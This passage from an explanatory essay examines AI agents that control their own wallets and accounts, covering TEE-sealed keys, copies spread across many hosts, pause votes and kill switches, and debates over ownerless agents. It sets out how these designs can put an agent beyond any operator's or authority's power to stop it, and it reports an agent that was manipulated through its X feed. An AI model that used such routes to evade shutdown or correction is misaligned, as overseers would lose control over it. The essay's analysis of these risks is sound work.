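In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research organisation Flashbots used a TEE to give an agent called TEE_HEE control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that they wanted to prove that no human was writing the agent's posts. Followers of an earlier chatbot, Truth Terminal, had to trust its creator about this. TEE_HEE's software replaced the X account's password with one that no person had seen, and posted every 30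 minutes.

The agent had sole control of its account for only seven days, after which the program released the credentials to the administrator. Even during that week, its control was incomplete. The agent ran on one machine, which the team could switch off at any time. Its language model ran elsewhere, and the team relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to run it faithfully. Anyone who controlled that service could have changed the agent's posts without its keys. The evidence for the experiment comes mainly from its makers. They published the code so that others could check the certificate, but their post has placeholders in place of some of the necessary links.

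Nous Research doesn't mention any release of the wallet's key, which was meant never to leave the protected hardware. If there was no other copy, nobody could have spent any money left in the wallet after the machine was switched off for good.

A TEE prevents people from copying a key, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgement about when to use it, so it would not have prevented the reply that moved the tokens out of Grok's wallet. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying agents on blockchains and TEEs for *Trustless Autonomy*. One had worked on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their computing and can create successors. He said attackers had flooded one agent's X feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned the token.

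The hardware isn't perfect either. Flashbots requires operators to run its current systems in cloud facilities it has vetted, because some attacks need physical access to the machine. Buterin writes that TEEs "get broken all the time", though he still thinks they greatly reduce leaks.

Eigen Labs, which builds infrastructure for what it calls sovereign agents, makes larger claims. *From wallet to company*, a post on its EigenCloud blog, describes Sovra, an agent that draws cartoons, runs inside a TEE and supposedly supports itself by reinvesting its income. Like Fortune Cat's account of itself, the post gives no income or starting balance, so Sovra may only be spending what somebody gave it. It also describes a hypothetical agent that runs a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays for its own hosting. If the hobbyist had built one of these agents, it would have been much harder for a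 thief to steal the wallet and equally hard for the hobbyist's family to recover the money.

### Copies on many hosts

Copies of an agent can run with several hosting companies at once, or on networks of computers owned by many different people. A captor who seizes one copy then doesn't get the others.

Spreading copies of an agent out makes them harder to shut down, but it can also make their money easier to steal. Suppose ten copies share a wallet key, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If authorities trying to shut down all ten have an independent 90% chance of finding each copy, the chance that they find every one is only about 35%. Separate wallets would limit what a single theft could take, but each copy would then have to cover its own costs.

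*Personality self-replicators* considers who could shut down such a group. A hosting company can switch off a server once it knows an agent is running there, but a small agent looks much like any other web application that calls a language model. A model company can refuse an agent's requests, but the agent can switch to another company or to a model that anyone can download. Card companies can cut off payments, but an agent that uses cryptocurrency tokens may be able to adopt new ones faster than anyone can block the old ones. eggsyntax compares the problem to stopping Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

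Reid and colleagues think agents like these are at the edge of what the organisations deploying them can control. Qu and colleagues would rather prevent the problem than punish someone afterwards, for instance by watching for unusual automated server rentals and making fully automated participation more expensive.

The most extreme case is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that even its author can't withdraw. Hu and Fangting note that halting one rogue contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. But language models have to run on ordinary computers, so an agent whose money is in a smart contract still depends on somebody's machines. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services.

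### Keeping captors out and letting others in

Sealed keys and scattered copies that keep a thief from taking over an agent also keep out an operator who has lost the key and a police officer with a warrant. These designs therefore remove some of the protection that the capture argument relies on. Stopping by default also makes capture less likely, but it does so by shutting the agent down.

The earlier model of competing risks shows how much design can change an agent's chance of becoming independent. Suppose an agent on free hosting would take 100 days on average to be captured, 1,000 to lapse and 1,000 to become independent. Independence comes first about 8% of the time. If sealed keys make capture ten times slower, this rises to 33%. If the agent has no sealed keys but has a 30-day permission, and so runs for only about 22 days after its operator disappears, it falls to about 2%. These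 rates are assumptions, as before, but slowing capture always raises the chance of independence unless it also slows independence or speeds up lapse.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper about an agent with its own key on a public blockchain, describes how such protections can add up. If the agent earns money and controls its own spending, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding money. If secure hardware holds the key, the operator can't stop the agent by withdrawing the key. If a committee replaces the agent's single source of outside data, no one person can cut that data off. If the agent can also create keys for its offspring, it can reproduce. Each change may look reasonable on its own, but together they produce a self-funding agent that reproduces and that no single operator can halt. The paper therefore says the agent should be allowed to earn or reproduce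 only once people have a way to vote to pause it.

A vote to pause seems a good compromise, because the power to stop an agent is worth much less to a thief than the power to direct it. A thief with a key that can only stop the newsletter agent can't spend its tips or write to its readers. They could demand a ransom for leaving it alone, but the hobbyist isn't there to pay. So an operator could give such a key to several people without making the agent much more attractive to captors.

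Many builders of ownerless agents would still object. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of these agents because it leaves a human in control. Spore.fun has a kill switch that doesn't depend on a person's decision. Its server stops running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. This shuts down failing agents but not the ones making money, which are the most likely to become independent.

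### The case for agents without owners

Most arguments for ownerless agents, which are built to keep running after their operators leave, start from distrust of people. Investors in a new cryptocurrency often worry that its founders will sell their share and disappear. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that this can't happen when the agent holds the keys. Another pointed out that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out an agreed policy. EigenCloud argues that when a start-up's founders leave, people who bought its tokens may have no real claim on the website, the code or the customer accounts. It says the business can outlast its founders if an agent holds all of these.

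The critics reply that ownerless agents replace trust in people with trust in a language model. Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma because the features that stop an operator from cheating also stop anyone from correcting the agent's mistakes. Courts may not be able to help, because the agent isn't a legal person and punishing its developers won't necessarily stop it. Qu and colleagues add that if crime pays better than honest work, an agent that has to support itself may turn to crime even if its developer meant well.

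Buterin objected to Automaton, the program for agents that must pay for their own computing. CryptoRank reports that its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it on 17 February 2026 as the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. Buterin replied on X two days later. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", he wrote in the post, which ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes in part. He thought that such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems. ForkLog reports that he also expects more powerful AI to increase the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he also questioned whether these agents are sovereign, because many of them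 depend on a few large model companies.

Buterin helped create the network that Automaton's wallets use, so his objection doesn't come from hostility to cryptocurrency. It also suggests a reason for renewable permissions apart from theft, which is that they limit how long a mistake can go uncorrected. With a monthly permission, the agent stops unless a person checks on it each month.

The advocates' argument is strongest for narrow jobs whose rules people can set in advance, such as paying out a fund on fixed dates. But an ordinary smart contract can do many of those jobs without a language model. A language model is useful for jobs that require judgement, which are also the jobs where someone is most likely to need to correct it.

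Some developers may also prefer not to be in control. One told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for an agent because it controlled whether the agent kept running. If responsibility follows control, giving up control looks like a way to avoid liability, but then the dealer whom the newsletter libelled would have nobody to sue. After the chatbot Truth Terminal came to control tokens worth millions of dollars, its creator considered a different solution, in which a charitable trust would own its assets and a board of trustees would guide its development.

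### Which designs are common

| Design | Who could capture the agent? | Who could rightfully stop it? | Where do its money and credentials end up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that runs out | A thief who arrives before the end date, or anyone who can renew the permission | The operator; without one, it stops by itself | The credentials expire; the money stays in its account or wallet unless the operator has arranged a transfer |
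| Signed instructions | Anyone who steals the owner key, breaks into the host or plants text the agent reads | Anyone with the owner key, the hosting company or the model company | They stay in place until they expire, run out or disappear with the host |
| Keys in a TEE | Anyone who can mislead the agent or alter its model's answers, and perhaps someone with physical access | Whoever runs the machine or supplies the model | They stay sealed in the hardware, and may be lost when it stops |
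| Copies on many hosts | Captors can take single copies, or all the money if the copies share a key | Each host can stop its own copies, but perhaps nobody can stop them all | They are divided among the copies or held in a shared wallet |

Most agents today probably use none of these designs consistently. They run on ordinary hosts with credentials that somebody set up once and may never have replaced. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026, separate from the one about unknown agents. At 43% of organisations, agents used shared or generic accounts, and at 31% they used a person's account. Closing such an account can disrupt other work, so the company has a reason to leave it open. Many respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and a few organisations had no way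 to revoke an agent's access. When asked what would help most, 32% chose short-lived access for each task.

Agents with sealed keys exist, mostly in cryptocurrency. Hu and colleagues refer to thousands of decentralised agents, but that category is broad and includes many whose models and social accounts are on ordinary company systems. Nobody has publicly shown an agent that pays for scattered copies of itself over a long period.

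The hobbyist could have gotten most of the benefits of an expiring permission without new technology by turning off automatic top-ups, paying the server's rent by hand each month and moving the tips out of the wallet. Few people are likely to do this, since they set up agents to avoid such chores.
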